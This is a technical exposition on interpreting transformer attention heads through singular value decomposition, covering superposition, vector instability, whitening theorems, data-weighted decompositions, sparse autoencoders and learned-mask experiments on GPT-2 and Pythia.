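A strong OV direction has no effect if the head never attends to tokens that contain it. Even if it does, averaging over many tokens can weaken the effect. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 100 tokens whose components along a read direction are independent, the variance of the average component is a hundredth of the variance for one token. A head with the same OV matrix that attends to a single token would typically write ten times as much along the paired write direction.

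An analyst can check whether a pattern affects where a head attends by multiplying its read direction $v_k$ by the QK matrix $W_{QK}$. The component of token $j$ along $v_k$ contributes $(x_i^\top W_{QK} v_k)(v_k \cdot x_j)$ to the attention score. If $W_{QK} v_k$ is close to zero, the pattern has almost no influence on attention, and the head reads it only from tokens that attract attention for other reasons. This can still happen regularly, as when a head attends to a word because it is a noun and copies the fact that it is plural. If $W_{QK} v_k$ is large, the pattern can attract or repel attention, depending on the current token.

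*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares the norms of a head's QK and OV matrices. It interprets a small QK norm with a large OV norm as a sign that the head attends evenly and writes a lot, as a head that counts tokens would. It interprets a large QK norm with concentrated attention scores as a sign of selective lookup, but the model must be run to see whether the scores are concentrated.

The norm of the QK matrix alone is weak evidence of how unevenly a head attends. A head with a large norm can still attend evenly if the norm comes from a key direction along which all tokens are alike. A small norm guarantees even attention only when it is tiny, because the input vectors can greatly increase the scores. In GPT-2 small, the normalised vectors have length 27.7, so a score can reach 96 times the largest singular value of the QK matrix, even after division by the usual constant. The best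 way to address the gating problem is to examine the attention weights on real text before interpreting the OV matrix.

### Features in superposition

The SVD gives at most 64 perpendicular read directions per head in GPT-2 small, so it cannot recover every feature in superposition and may not recover any of them exactly.

Suppose a head responds to two features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, with an angle of 60 degrees between them. For each it writes a separate output, $g_1$ or $g_2$, and these are perpendicular and have length one:

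$$M = g_1 f_1^\top + g_2 f_2^\top .$$

This matrix has singular values of 1.22 and 0.71. Up to scaling, the stronger pair of singular vectors reads $f_1 + f_2$ and writes $g_1 + g_2$, and the weaker pair reads $f_1 - f_2$ and writes $g_1 - g_2$. Each read direction is at least 30 degrees from both features, and each write direction is 45 degrees from both outputs.

The word list for the stronger pair of singular vectors would mix two topics. The list for the weaker pair would have one topic at each end, which could look like a deliberate contrast even though the head only performs two separate tasks. Either kind of list is therefore a reason to suspect that the decomposition has mixed separate tasks. The two read directions still span the correct plane, so a claim that the head reads somewhere in this plane is safer than a claim about either direction.

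Methods that allow more directions than dimensions can represent such features, but the matrix alone doesn't determine which directions to choose. For example, the sum and difference directions that the SVD returns describe $M$ exactly as well as $f_1$ and $f_2$ do. Choosing $f_1$ and $f_2$ instead requires extra information, such as the fact that real inputs usually contain only one of them at a time.

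### Unstable vectors

When singular values are nearly equal, a small change to the matrix can rotate their singular vectors by a large angle. For example, the matrix $\mathrm{diag}(1.01,\ 1)$ has singular vectors along the coordinate axes. Changing both off-diagonal entries from 0 to 0.01 rotates them by 32 degrees, though the matrix's output for any given input barely changes.

Wedin's theorem limits how far a singular vector can turn. Let $E$ be the change to the matrix, $\|E\|$ its largest singular value, and $g_k$ the distance from $\sigma_k$ to the nearest other singular value, counting zero if the matrix lacks full rank. If $\|E\| < g_k$, each vector in pair $k$ turns by an angle $\theta$ with

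$$\sin\theta \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt2\,\|E\|}{g_k - \|E\|} .$$

In the example, $\|E\|$ and the gap are both 0.01, so the theorem gives no guarantee. In the idealised exponential spectrum for GPT-2 medium, a change with $\|E\| = 0.01$ can turn the top vectors by at most 1.9 degrees and the bottom ones, where the gaps are much smaller, by at most 54 degrees.

To spot unstable vectors, an analyst can add a little noise to the weights, repeat the SVD, and compare each vector with its earlier version. The analyst should treat vectors that mix only with their neighbours as a block. The space they span is stable if a wide gap separates the block's singular values from the others. The projection kernel that Yamagiwa and colleagues use avoids the instability of individual vectors by comparing whole subspaces.

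This problem can arise even without noise. If a head applies exactly the same gain to ten perpendicular features, those features are valid singular vectors, but the software will almost certainly return mixtures of them.

### Cancelled and duplicated outputs

A later head may cancel part of what earlier components wrote, as suppression head 10.7 can in GPT-2 small. Several heads may also write the same thing, in which case removing one changes little.

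*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) gives an example of such backup. Wang computed composition scores between all pairs of components that could communicate in GPT-2 small and grouped the heads into communities based on their strongest connections. One community of 30 heads contains all five of the model's known induction heads. Wang then measured how much better the model predicts the second copy of a block of 128 random tokens than the first. Freezing the outputs of the five induction heads at their average values removed 60.8 per cent of this advantage, and freezing the whole community removed 94.7 per cent. Freezing random groups with the same number of heads in each layer removed a median of 1.9 per cent.

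The other 25 heads therefore support much of the copying that remains without the induction heads, though each does almost nothing on its own. An analyst who removed them one at a time would conclude that they are irrelevant.

Heads that write in similar or opposite directions may duplicate or cancel each other's output, but only if they are active on the same text, which the weights alone can't show. Wang describes the map as showing the channels that the weights permit, and these are very common. On average over the three types of composition, 47 per cent of the pairs of heads in GPT-2 small score at least two standard deviations above chance. Wang therefore compares each pair with others of the same type and the same distance between layers, which leaves 1,051 of 28,512 possible connections. The best way to address these limits is to use the weights to choose groups of heads, then test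 each group as a whole.

### A toy model in which singular vectors match features

Given these obstacles, it is surprising that singular vectors ever match features. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) investigated when and why they do. They studied QK matrices. The left singular vectors of their matrix $\Omega = W_Q^\top W_K$ describe patterns in the current token, and the right ones describe patterns in the tokens it may attend to.

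They extended Elhage and colleagues' 2022 toy model of superposition. A toy model is useful because its true features are known.

1. Each feature has a learned direction. A token is the sum of the directions of the features it contains, each multiplied by a random strength.
2. One part of the model tries to recover the feature strengths from the token. Overlap between features causes errors, so training pushes them apart.
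3. An attention head compares tokens and learns to attend when a chosen pair of features is present, one in each token.
4. Training adjusts the feature directions and the head's weights together.

Without an attention head, 20 features in 10 dimensions formed ten pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When the researchers added a head that responds to one pair of features, its QK matrix developed a single large singular value. The left singular vector matched the feature for the current token, and the right singular vector matched the feature for the attended token. Those two features also became perpendicular to all the others.

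The result extended to several pairs of features. With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs relevant to the head, all 40 features matched singular vectors. In a smaller model with four pairs, the matches formed one at a time during training, starting with the pair that affected attention most. The matches held across changes to the number of features, the head's size, the context length and the random seed, but failed when features were so rare that the two in a pair seldom occurred together.

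Two aspects of the design favour alignment. In the runs with several pairs, each pair has a different target strength, which helps keep the singular values apart. With equal strengths, the SVD would not favour individual features over mixtures of them. The model also has only one head, which leaves enough dimensions for each feature that matters to have its own. In the larger run, 40 features occupy 40 of the 50 dimensions and the other 60 features share the remaining ten. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small have 9,216 singular pairs in total but share only 768 dimensions, so not every pair can have a dimension to itself.

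The researchers also gave a head more pairs of features than it had dimensions. The strongest pairs kept their own singular vectors, and the weakest pairs shared the one that had the smallest singular value. If real heads behave this way, superposition mainly affects the singular vectors with the smallest singular values.

### The whitening theorem

Franco and colleagues also prove a theorem about a head that responds to one pair of features, $x_1$ in the current token and $y_1$ in the attended token. Let the columns of $X$ be all the features that can occur in the current token, and let $\Sigma_X = XX^\top$ be their Gram matrix, which records how crowded each direction is. $\Sigma_Y$ is the same for the attended tokens. After ideal training, the QK matrix is

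$$\Omega^\star = \alpha\,\big(\Sigma_X^{-1} x_1\big)\big(\Sigma_Y^{-1} y_1\big)^\top ,$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number. The matrix has rank one, so its singular vectors lie along $\Sigma_X^{-1} x_1$ and $\Sigma_Y^{-1} y_1$. These are covariance-whitened versions of the features, which means that they lean away from crowded directions.

For example, let the Gram matrix be $\mathrm{diag}(4,\ 2)$ and the feature lie along $(1, 1)$. The singular vector lies along $(1/4,\ 1/2)$, or $(1, 2)$, which is 18 degrees away from the feature. Six features of length one that give this Gram matrix are $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$, $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$, three copies of $(1, 0)$, and $(0, 1)$. If we use the singular vector as a detector and scale it so that its response to the feature along $(1, 1)$ is 1, its squared responses to the other five add up to 1.67, compared with 2 for a detector along the feature itself,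 scaled the same way.

The singular vector is therefore the direction that best detects the feature, which may differ from the direction that represents it. Multiplying $(1, 2)$ by the Gram matrix gives $(4, 4)$ and recovers the feature's direction. If the features are spread equally in all directions, the Gram matrix is a multiple of the identity and no correction is needed.

The proof compares the trained head with a teacher head that supplies the correct attention weights. Training can reach the lowest possible loss only if the trained head matches those weights exactly, so the two heads' scores can differ only by a constant across the attended tokens. Subtracting one token's score from another's removes the constant. If the features span the whole space, averaging over all inputs then forces the two matrices to be equal.

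The teacher's matrix already has the whitened form by definition. It is the least-squares approximation to an ideal head that responds only when both features are present, and such a head usually can't exist when features outnumber dimensions. The theorem proves that training recovers this teacher, but the whitening comes from the choice of teacher. The toy model is better evidence that ordinary training favours such directions, because its target attention depends directly on the feature strengths.

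Another theorem covers features that are almost evenly spread. Unevenness here is the largest relative deviation of the Gram matrix from a multiple of the identity. If it is the same for both tokens, the theorem gives a meaningful limit only when it is below about 0.11. The researchers estimated this value for GPT-2 small using sparse autoencoders, which learn a long list of candidate feature directions from activations. They found values between 10 and 55, so the theorem gives no guarantee for that model.

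They therefore froze an uneven set of features in the toy model and trained only the head. At unevenness close to the highest level in GPT-2, the average cosine between a feature and its best-matching singular vector was still above 0.75. This match is weaker than it sounds, because a random direction would have an average cosine of about 0.61 with the best-matching of ten perpendicular vectors in ten dimensions. Correcting for the Gram matrix improved the match considerably.

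### Evidence from Pythia and GPT-2

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so Franco and colleagues tested an indirect prediction. The score for a current token $r$ and an attended token $s$ is a sum over singular pairs:

$$r^\top \Omega\, s = \sum_k (r \cdot u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k \cdot s) .$$

If singular vectors match features and only a few relevant features are present, a few terms should account for most of the score. Because only differences between scores affect attention, the researchers replaced $s$ with the attended token minus the average of the others.

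In 12 Pythia-160M heads from the indirect-object circuit, tested on one prompt, the sums became more concentrated during training. By the end, one to four terms were typically enough to reach the full value, though this was clearer in some heads than in others. In GPT-2, tested on 128 prompts, most of the examined heads also needed only a few terms. The largest terms in Pythia often came from the smallest singular values, which is further evidence against ranking directions by singular value alone.

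Counting terms this way can make a sum look more concentrated than it is. If the terms are 5, −3 and −1, the 5 alone exceeds their total of 1. But the researchers' other measure avoids this problem by using absolute values, and it shows the same trend in Pythia.

In a control experiment, randomly rotating the singular vectors while keeping the singular values made the concentration disappear, so a few large singular values can't explain it. This shows that the trained orientation matters. But rotating the vectors produces a different matrix, so the control doesn't compare the SVD with other ways of splitting the same trained matrix into 64 terms. The evidence is compatible with singular vectors matching features, but it doesn't establish that any particular vector does.

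### Does the argument carry over to OV matrices?

The theorem doesn't apply directly to OV matrices, because its proof relies on attention weights as the training target. A similar argument works for the read side under stronger assumptions. Suppose a head should write a vector $g$ when feature $x_1$ is present and nothing otherwise. If features occur independently and equally often, and we subtract averages, the matrix with the smallest squared error is

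$$M = g\,\big(\Sigma_X^{-1} x_1\big)^\top .$$

The read direction is again the whitened feature, and the write direction is $g$, which in a real model depends on what later components respond to. Suppose each feature $x_j$ has its own later component that reads along the whitened direction $\Sigma_X^{-1} x_j$. By least squares, the vector that best activates the component for $x_1$ without disturbing the others is $x_1$ itself. In this idealised case, only a head's read directions need correcting for whitening.

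A head's OV matrix receives only what the head attends to, so the relevant Gram matrix should describe features in the attended tokens, weighted by attention. This Gram matrix cannot be computed from the head's weights alone.

With several features, the best matrix is a sum of such terms. The SVD recovers the individual terms only if the whitened features are perpendicular to each other, the written vectors are too, and the strengths are all different. A head that has to copy any of 50,000 tokens through 64 dimensions can't meet these conditions, but a head that sends one or two simple signals might. The inhibition heads in GPT-2 small are consistent with this, since one component stood out in each head.

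No theorem therefore justifies reading the singular vectors of an OV matrix as features in general. As with attention scores, an analyst could test whether a few of the terms $\sigma_k (v_k \cdot x)\, u_k$ make up most of a head's output on a given text, after subtracting its average output, but even a positive result would not identify the features themselves.

### What the weights show that test inputs may miss

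The results of an activation study depend on the texts chosen. A head that matters only for French text appears inactive in a study of English, although its OV matrix does not change with the text. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations, can also find information that the model never uses, as Franco and colleagues point out. Weight-space analysis avoids this problem because a read direction with a large singular value is at least something the head would respond to.

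The analysis takes so little compute that exhaustive searches are possible. Wang's complete map of GPT-2 small covers about 630 million pairs of components and takes 15 seconds to compute on one consumer graphics card. The map of Pythia-6.9B takes 11 minutes. Previous-token head 4.11 ranked as the strongest source of key composition for every induction head in the GPT-2 map, although no behaviour had been chosen in advance.

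The map is also related to activity on real text. In GPT-2 small, Wang looked at pairs of MLP neurons where the absolute cosine between one neuron's write direction and the other's read direction is at least 0.5. Their activations had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs.

However, collecting activations to rank directions within a head can also take little compute. In one small question-answering model, Sanyal and colleagues got the same scores whether they used one example or 256 to measure the inputs. The compute savings from weight-space analysis are therefore clearest when there are many combinations to search.

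The most distinctive advantage of analysing the weights alone is that it can reveal responses that no test input triggers. Suppose all the test inputs for the worked example lie along $(1, -1)$. Activations would then reveal only the singular value of 2.24, and the data-aware ranking would give the top pair a score of zero. Yet an input along $(1, 1)$ would produce an output three times as long as the output from a test input of the same size. Someone searching for behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger would want to know about that pair.

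If no training input has any component along a read direction, the gradient for the value matrix is zero along it, and weight decay gradually shrinks the matrix's response to it, including any response left over from random initialisation. This holds only roughly in practice, because AdamW rescales each weight's update separately. Still, a large singular value on a direction that stays inactive in testing is a hint that the test set lacks something the training data contained.

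## Measuring and testing the directions that inputs use

Running a model on real text shows how much each singular pair contributes to a head's output. Changing or deleting the pair shows whether the model's predictions depend on it. A pair can contribute a lot to the output but have little effect on predictions, because later layers may not use its contribution or may cancel it.

### Recording what a head writes

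For a prepared OV matrix, the measurement has four steps.

1. Run the model on a set of texts. Record the head's attention weights and the normalised residual-stream vectors that enter its block, without the gain, which the OV matrix already includes.
2. At each position $i$, average the vectors using the attention weights: $\bar x_i = \sum_j A_{ij} x_j$.
3. Project the average on each read direction and multiply by the singular value: $c_{ik} = \sigma_k\,(v_k \cdot \bar x_i)$.
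4. Rank the pairs by the average of $c_{ik}^2$ over all positions.

The number $c_{ik}$ is the amount the head writes along write direction $u_k$. The write directions are perpendicular and have length one, so the squares $c_{ik}^2$ at a position add up to the squared length of the head's output there, and each square is one pair's share of that squared length.

There is no need to store the 768-number averages. The amounts also equal the dot products of the head's output with its write directions, so the 64-number averages $r_i$ from inside the head are enough. If the rows of `z` hold these averages with the value bias removed, the code is short:

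```
coef = z.double() @ (W_O.T @ write)  # row: position, column: pair
total = coef.pow(2).mean(0)
varying = coef.var(0)
```

The last two lines can rank the pairs very differently. Ahmad and colleagues measured projections in GPT-2 small on prompts such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't", which the model should continue with "he" or "she". Multiplying their average projections by the singular values gives the amounts written:

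| Pair | Singular value | Top tokens | Amount on "he" prompts | Amount on "she" prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.9.0 | 9.15 | her, she | −2.5 | 6.0 |
| 9.7.1 | 8.87 | His, his | 1.0 | −4.0 |
| 11.7.0 | 22.07 | herself, Her | 16.7 | 17.1 |

Pair 11.7.0 writes the most by a wide margin, and its word list is clearly feminine. But it writes almost the same amount on both kinds of prompt, so it can't help the model predict the right pronoun. It would rank first of the three pairs by average square but last by variance.

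The output may be constant because Ahmad and colleagues keep the biases inside the matrix. Moving the biases out first would show whether the text contributes anything to this direction's output. For a particular distinction, such as gender, ranking directions by the difference between the two groups' averages is better than ranking them by the average square or the variance over all text.

### The principal components of a head's output

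The ranking above only reorders the singular pairs of the OV matrix $M$. Including the data in the decomposition also changes their directions.

Let $C$ be the second-moment matrix of the attention-weighted inputs, which is the average of $\bar x_i \bar x_i^\top$ over all recorded positions. The head's output is $y_i = M \bar x_i$, so the second-moment matrix of the output is

$$\frac1N \sum_i y_i y_i^\top = M C M^\top = \big(M C^{1/2}\big)\big(M C^{1/2}\big)^\top ,$$

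where $C^{1/2}$ is the symmetric matrix whose square is $C$. Now take the SVD of the product in brackets, $M C^{1/2} = P S R^\top$. Because $R^\top R$ is the identity,

$$M C M^\top = P S^2 P^\top .$$

The columns of $P$ are therefore the eigenvectors of the output's second-moment matrix, or the principal components of the output. Each squared singular value $s_k^2$ is the mean square of the head's output along the corresponding column. Subtracting the average input before computing $C$ turns this into ordinary principal component analysis, which removes the part of the output that is the same on every text.

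In the worked example, $M$ has rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). Suppose the two input coordinates are uncorrelated, with average squares of 4 and 1. Then $C^{1/2}$ is $\mathrm{diag}(2, 1)$, and $M C^{1/2}$ has rows (6, 0) and (8, 5). Its singular values are 10.83 and 2.77, so the first component accounts for 94 per cent of the average squared output. Its write direction is 59.5 degrees above the horizontal, compared with 71.6 degrees for the top write direction of the weights alone.

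Each component $p_k$ has two associated input vectors, which generally differ. The first is the detector $M^\top p_k$, whose dot product with an input is the amount of $p_k$ in the output. The second is the pattern $C^{1/2} r_k$, where $r_k$ is column $k$ of $R$. The head maps the pattern to exactly $s_k p_k$. The pattern is also the average of the recorded inputs, with each input weighted in proportion to the amount of $p_k$ it produces. For the first component in the example, the detector is 40.9 degrees above the horizontal and the pattern is 12.2 degrees above. The pattern is closer to the first coordinate axis because the inputs vary more along that axis.

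In practice the calculation fits in 64 dimensions, with no need for the square root of a 768 × 768 matrix. Using `Q_O` and `R_O` from the QR factorisation of the output matrix:

```
z = z.double()
S_r = z.T @ z / len(z)
power, vecs = torch.linalg.eigh(R_O @ S_r @ R_O.T)
pcs = Q_O @ vecs.flip(1)             # strongest component first
detect = W_V.T @ (W_O.T @ pcs)
```

Keeping only the first few components gives the best approximation of that rank to the head's output on the recorded text. Replacing $M$ with another matrix $N$ gives an average squared error of $\|(M - N)\,C^{1/2}\|_F^2$, and the Eckart–Young theorem shows that truncating the SVD of $M C^{1/2}$ minimizes this error for a given rank.

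The components depend on the dataset as much as on the head. They change when an analyst switches from news articles to computer code, whereas the singular vectors of $M$ stay the same and can be used to compare the two datasets. It also helps to check how much of the output comes from attention to the first token of a text. A head that attends mainly to that token from most positions produces a large component that reflects only this attention pattern.

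### What sparse autoencoders add

Principal components are perpendicular, so they mix overlapping features just as singular vectors do. For example, the two-feature head from the previous section reads features $f_1$ and $f_2$, which are 60 degrees apart, and writes $g_1 + \tfrac12 g_2$ for the first and $\tfrac12 g_1 + g_2$ for the second. If every input contains exactly one of the features, and both are equally common and equally strong, the principal components point along $g_1 + g_2$ and $g_1 - g_2$, and the head never writes along either of these lines.

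A sparse autoencoder can separate the two cases because it reconstructs each activation vector from a learned list of directions, with a penalty that keeps most of them inactive. In the example, if the list contains the two lines along which the head writes, each output needs only one active direction. The list can also contain many more directions than the space has dimensions.

The main drawback of sparse autoencoders is the compute needed to train them. Golden points out in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* that the autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B required substantial compute across many layers and list sizes, and that each new model needs its own. Their reconstructions are also approximate, and the directions they find depend on the training text, the length of the list and the strength of the penalty. The SVD of an OV matrix is exact, takes well under a second and has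 no settings to tune.

Singular value decomposition works well with an autoencoder, which supplies a list of feature directions $d$ for the residual stream. An analyst can compute $M d$ to see what the head would write for each feature, or $v_k \cdot d$ to see which features the read direction $v_k$ mixes. A head with 64 read directions may respond to hundreds of features, and the autoencoder's list can help to name them.

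### Decompositions of a single text

Several other methods apply the SVD to attention, and the descriptions of some include the word "value", but they decompose different matrices, so their singular vectors are not interchangeable with those of the OV matrix.

| Method | Matrix | What its singular vectors describe |
|---|---|---|
| SVD of the weights | OV matrix | input and output patterns, the same for every text |
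| Data-weighted SVD | $M C^{1/2}$ | output patterns across a dataset |
| Effective attention | value vectors of one text | combinations of token positions, and directions inside the head |
| Prompt-specific tracing | QK matrix | patterns that affect where a head attends |
| Local linear map | whole model, frozen on one text | input and output patterns for that text |
| Value changes | difference between two runs | combinations of positions, and output patterns |

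Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, used the SVD to remove the part of a head's attention weights that has no effect on its output. For a 128-token text, the value vectors of a 64-dimensional head form a $128 \times 64$ matrix $V$, so at least 64 directions in the space of attention weights have no effect when multiplied by $V$. The SVD of $V$ finds these directions, and subtracting the attention weights' projection onto them leaves the effective attention.

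Suppose a head has one internal dimension and three tokens have values of 1, 1 and 2. Attention weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give an output of 1.2. The effective weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4 give the same output, but the third token has the most weight instead of the least. Effective weights can be negative and don't have to add up to one.

This considerably changed the attention patterns seen in BERT. Many heads seem to attend mostly to a separator token that marks the end of a sentence, which appears as a vertical stripe in a plot of the weights. On a paraphrase task, the share of plots with only this pattern fell from 31.8 to 13.0 per cent, while the share with blocks of attention within or between sentences rose from 3.4 to 25.5 per cent. BERT's classification token remained important, contrary to an earlier suggestion based on one example.

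These percentages are estimates because they come from a classifier trained on ordinary attention plots, which never contain negative weights. Effective attention is only one of many sets of weights that give the same output, the one with the smallest sum of squares. Each text has its own value vectors, so the method needs a new SVD for every head and every text.

Prompt-specific tracing asks why a head attended to a particular token. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, describe a method called ACC++ that answers this from a single run of the model:

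1. Choose a head and a pair of tokens, one of which attends to the other.
2. Split each token's residual-stream vector into the outputs of all earlier components.
3. Project every output on every singular vector of the head's QK matrix. Each combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
4. Estimate how much each signal raises the attention weight, then remove the strongest ones until the weight falls below a threshold.

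Repeating the procedure for the heads that sent the signals builds a circuit for that prompt. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the average circuit had 154 connections, compared with 639 for an earlier version of the method. Most signals used a single singular direction.

A language model then described each signal based on texts that activate it strongly, and a second step tested whether such texts could be told apart from random ones using the description. The descriptions did better than chance for 63 per cent of signals in GPT-2 small, 50 per cent in Pythia-160M and 31 per cent in Gemma-2 2B. The median accuracy in GPT-2 small was 0.70, close to the 0.76 reported elsewhere for sparse autoencoder features. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that passing this test means only that a description is better than noise.

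ACC++ also handles rotary position encoding by moving the rotation from the QK matrix into the token vectors, so each head has a single matrix to decompose. The singular directions then apply to the rotated vectors, which depend on position.

The same idea is simpler for an OV matrix, because no softmax follows it. With the attention weights and normalisation held fixed, the amount written along $u_k$ is a plain sum over earlier components:

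$$c_{ik} = \sigma_k \sum_m \sum_j A_{ij}\,\big(v_k \cdot o_{m,j}\big),$$

where $o_{m,j}$ is the normalised output of component $m$ at position $j$. An analyst can read off which components supplied the signal without estimating anything.

Golden's method, presented at a 2025 workshop, decomposes a whole model for one prompt. It freezes the attention weights, the normalisation factors and the non-linear part of each MLP at the values they take on that prompt. The frozen model is linear, with one matrix per input token, and reproduces the original model's output with a relative error below $10^{-13}$. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the leading input directions of Llama 3.2 3B correspond to words such as "bridge" and "Marin", and the output directions correspond to possible next words such as "most" and "first".

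The accuracy alone is weak evidence for Golden's matrices. For a single input $x$ with output $y$, the rank-one matrix $y x^\top / \|x\|^2$ also reproduces the output exactly, and it explains nothing. The stronger evidence is that Golden's matrices come from freezing parts of the real computation. They are valid only for the exact prompt, since changing a word would also change the frozen parts. They also combine all heads and MLPs, so their singular vectors don't belong to any one head.

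### Which parts of a change matter

A decomposition can also focus on the difference between two runs. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) added a vector for a concept to a model's hidden state at one of ten positions, without changing the text, and asked the model which position they had altered. In each of three models, they identified 32 heads that affect whether the model reports any change at all.

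For each head and trial, they computed the change in the value vectors, $\Delta V$, and took the SVD of $W_O (\Delta V)^\top$. Each singular pair, which they call a mode, combines a pattern across positions with a direction in the residual stream. The head's response depends on the mode's singular value and on how well the attention weights match its pattern across positions.

The models located some concepts more easily than others. For the five leading modes, the singular values were only 1.04 to 1.22 times larger for the easier concepts, while the match with attention was 1.13 to 3.85 times larger. The easier and harder concepts therefore differed more in how the heads read the change than in the size of the change, and the weights alone could not have shown this.

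Removing the five leading modes from every selected head lowered accuracy almost as much as removing the whole contribution of the value changes. Removing all the other modes lowered it by at most four percentage points, even though they carried a substantial share of the output's squared length. Ranking directions by their contribution to the output therefore helps researchers choose which to test, but it doesn't show how much removing them would lower accuracy.

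### Deleting a direction

The simplest intervention on an OV matrix is to subtract one term:

$$M' = M - \sigma_k u_k v_k^\top .$$

In a running model, the same edit amounts to replacing $W_O$ with $W_O - u_k u_k^\top W_O$, which stops the head from writing along $u_k$.

The 2022 blog post on GPT-2 medium tested a direction in head 22.3 whose top tokens are about fire. On a prompt that strongly suggests the word "fire", deleting this direction lowered the word's log-probability much more than deleting other singular directions from the same head. Deleting the "ice" direction raised the log-probability of "fire".

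However, the edit rarely changed the model's overall behaviour. The authors attribute this to processing being spread across many heads and MLPs, and suggest that a useful edit would have to remove several directions at once.

Even the specific effect is weaker evidence than it appears, because head 22.3 is in the second-to-last layer and most of what it writes goes almost directly to the unembedding. If the head writes a positive amount along a direction that raises the score of "fire", removing that component has to lower the score unless the last layers compensate. The experiment confirms that the head uses the direction on this prompt, which the word list alone could not show, but it doesn't show that the direction represents fire in general.

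Deletion also removes any constant part of the output. Setting pair 11.7.0 in GPT-2 small to zero would remove about 17 units of a feminine direction from both kinds of prompt, which might change many predictions even though the pair carries no information about gender. Replacing the amount with its average over the dataset would remove only the variation and keep the constant part. Replacing it with its value on a contrasting prompt is more specific still, since it changes only what differs between the two prompts.

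### Learned masks over all of GPT-2 small

Ahmad and colleagues tested thousands of directions together. They decomposed every QK matrix, every OV matrix and both matrices of every MLP in GPT-2 small, and gave each singular direction a mask $m_k$ between 0 and 1. An optimiser then adjusted the masks to minimise

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p \,\|\, p_{\mathcal M}\big) + \lambda \sum_k m_k ,$$

with the model's weights frozen. The first term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the masked model's predictions $p_{\mathcal M}$ are from the original predictions $p$. The second term pushes masks towards zero, so a direction keeps a high mask only if it helps to reproduce the original predictions.

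In an OV or MLP matrix, a mask of zero does not set the direction's output to zero. Each prompt has a corrupted partner, a similar text with a different correct answer, and the masked term mixes the two:

$$\sigma_k\,\big(m_k\, v_k \cdot x + (1 - m_k)\, v_k \cdot x_{\text{corrupt}}\big)\, u_k .$$

When a direction's mask is zero, the direction takes its value from the corrupted prompt. Masked QK directions are removed instead, because mixing in scores from the corrupted prompt could produce misleading attention.

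The experiments used the indirect-object task, the pronoun task described above, and Greater-Than, in which the model completes text such as "The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13" with a later year. The researchers counted a direction as removed if its mask ended below 0.01.

| Task | Directions removed | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked (original) | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
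| Indirect object | 91.3% | 0.21 | 0.70 (0.79) | 0.77 |
| Greater-Than | 95.2% | 0.23 | not reported | 0.33 |
| Gender pronoun | 96.8% | 0.13 | 0.75 (0.77) | 0.86 |

The masked model does well on the pronoun task, losing two percentage points of accuracy with about 3 per cent of its directions. It loses nine points on the indirect-object task. If the KL divergence of 0.21 is in natural-logarithm units, as is usual, the masked model typically gives a token drawn from the original model's predictions about 19 per cent less probability than the original model does.

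Greater-Than is harder to judge because each prompt has many correct answers. An exact match presumably means that both models rank the same token first, which happened on only a third of prompts. On the rest, the masked model could often have chosen a different year that was also correct, but without an accuracy figure there's no way to tell how often it did. The table therefore doesn't support the paper's claim that the effect on performance is minimal for this task. Comparing the total probability on later years with the total on earlier ones would test that claim.

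The remaining set is also larger than the percentages suggest. GPT-2 small has about 37,000 directions by this method of counting: 9,216 in QK matrices, 9,360 in OV matrices and the rest in MLPs. The masked model for the indirect-object task still uses about 3,200 of them. The paper reports only a combined percentage, so the share of OV directions among those 3,200 is unknown.

The model may still use a direction that has a low mask. Pair 11.7.0 has a mask of about 0.00001 on the pronoun task, although it writes more than any other pair in the researchers' list of pronoun directions. It writes nearly the same amount for either gender, so replacing its value with the one from the corrupted prompt changes almost nothing. The replacement preserves whatever the two prompts share, such as grammar or the expectation of a pronoun, so the masks find the directions that carry the difference between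 them.

### Why learned masks beat the largest singular values

Ahmad and colleagues report that the learned masks gave a much lower KL divergence than keeping the directions with the largest singular values or keeping a random set. The appendix they cite for details has no figures for either comparison, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

The masks' advantage over the largest singular values is unsurprising, since the masks were trained on prompts and the model's own predictions, while the ranking by singular value used no data. The comparison is good evidence against choosing directions by singular value, consistent with the earlier results on inhibition heads.

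Masks trained only on singular directions are not evidence that these directions are the right units. Such evidence would require training masks in the same way on other sets of directions. For example, one could randomly rotate the 64 read directions of each head, rotate the write directions to match so that the matrix stays the same, and learn masks for the resulting terms. If these masks needed many more terms to reach the same KL divergence, the SVD would capture something that other decompositions do not. The principal components of each head's output would be a stronger comparison, since they already depend on the data.

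Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation. Their masks can scale singular directions but not rotate them, so if the model uses a direction halfway between two singular vectors, the masks have to keep both.

### What the directions of head 9.6 describe

The paper's main example is head 9.6, a mover head in the indirect-object circuit. It assigns separate functions to three singular directions, numbered from one:

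| Direction | Proposed function | Mask | Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | detects the first token of the text | 0.53 | QK |
| 7 | separates names from actions | 0.64 | QK |
| 28 | detects prominent names | 0.97 | QK |

All three come from the QK matrix, so they describe what determines where the head attends, not what it writes. They are therefore not evidence that its OV matrix divides into separate functions. The same applies to the paper's examples from heads 9.9 and 10.0 and to its analysis of the Greater-Than task.

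The evidence for the labels varies. Direction 7 separates its two groups clearly, with average scores of 3.52 for names and −4.44 for words such as "went" and "gave". Direction 28 is less clear. "Kevin" scores 5.22 at the first mention and 2.07 at the second, but "and" scores between 2.92 and 3.85. In head 10.0, one direction favours the correct name in 54 to 59 per cent of cases, little better than choosing between two names at random.

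### Reversing a pronoun

The paper's evidence on OV directions comes from the pronoun task. Ahmad and colleagues took the OV directions whose top tokens are masculine or feminine pronouns and replaced the component along each direction with its average for the opposite gender. They added the resulting change to the residual stream at the end of the model, and also tried multiplying it by factors of up to 20.

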